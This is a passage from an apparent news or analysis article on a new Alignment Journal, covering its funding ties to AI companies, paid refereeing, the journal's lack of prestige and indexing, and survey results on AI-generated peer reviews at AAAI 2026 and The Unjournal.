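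One reader asked the journal's organizers what they would do if an AI company offered money in the hope of making its own kind of research more prestigious. They replied that the money was probably not worth the risk of actual or perceived bias, but that they might consider gifts from individual employees. Some ties to companies already exist. Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind, Hutter and Krakovna work there, and Tsimerman is on OpenAI's safety team. It would be hard to assemble a board of leading alignment researchers without any such ties.

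The founders also worry that outsiders will see paying referees as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". If university departments took that view, they might give a publication in the journal less weight than one in a journal of the same quality that doesn't pay referees.

### Prestige and indexing

The objection about prestige from 2021 still applies. A young researcher with a strong theoretical paper can submit it to NeurIPS, which every hiring committee in computer science recognises, or to the Alignment Journal, which has published no articles. Authors can't publish the same work elsewhere after the Alignment Journal has accepted it. They can publish a conference paper first and then submit a much-expanded version to the journal, as the proposer had suggested in 2021, but adding proofs that the conference version left out isn't enough.

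To address this, the founders plan to rely on the prestige of the editors and advisers, and to give awards to the best papers. Awards would let them accept good but unspectacular work and still signal which papers are outstanding. They concede that much of a paper's prestige would then depend on editors' choices, which authors can't easily appeal, instead of referees' decisions.

Universities in many countries also check whether a journal appears in an index such as Web of Science or Scopus. The founders promise a permanent identifier for each article, a serial number for the journal and free access for readers. These make papers easy to cite, but they don't get the journal into an index. Scopus, for example, normally considers a journal only after about two years of publishing. Until the journal is indexed, a search of those two indexes, like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's, would miss everything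 it publishes, and a count based on that search would make alignment theory look scarcer than it is.

### Reviews by AI

The shortage of referees would matter less if AI could review papers. For its 2026 conference, AAAI had an AI system review all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. The reviews took less than a day, cost under $1 a paper, and included no scores or recommendations. The Alignment Journal summarised the results in April.

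Participants answered 5,834 questionnaires and on average rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The biggest advantage was in finding technical errors. The most common complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty and importance, followed by nitpicking. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that humans would struggle to find, and 49% said it had missed problems that humans would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their own assessment.

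The Unjournal's early results on overall judgement are more encouraging. It compared human and AI ratings of between 33 and 45 papers, depending on the model. The strongest models agreed with human evaluators about as well as the evaluators agreed with each other. But the sample is small, and matching human evaluators isn't much of an achievement if they disagree a lot with each other.

The founders of the Alignment Journal wrote in April that language models still struggled to assess a long paper as a whole but were good at finding smaller mistakes. They plan to use AI to suggest referees and to flag mistakes that an editor can verify, such as a faulty step in a proof. They may also give referees an AI report, but only after the referees have submitted their own, to avoid swaying their first impression. A specialised service charges $30 to $50 for such a report, while the founders are prepared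 to spend $3,000 on human referees for the same paper.
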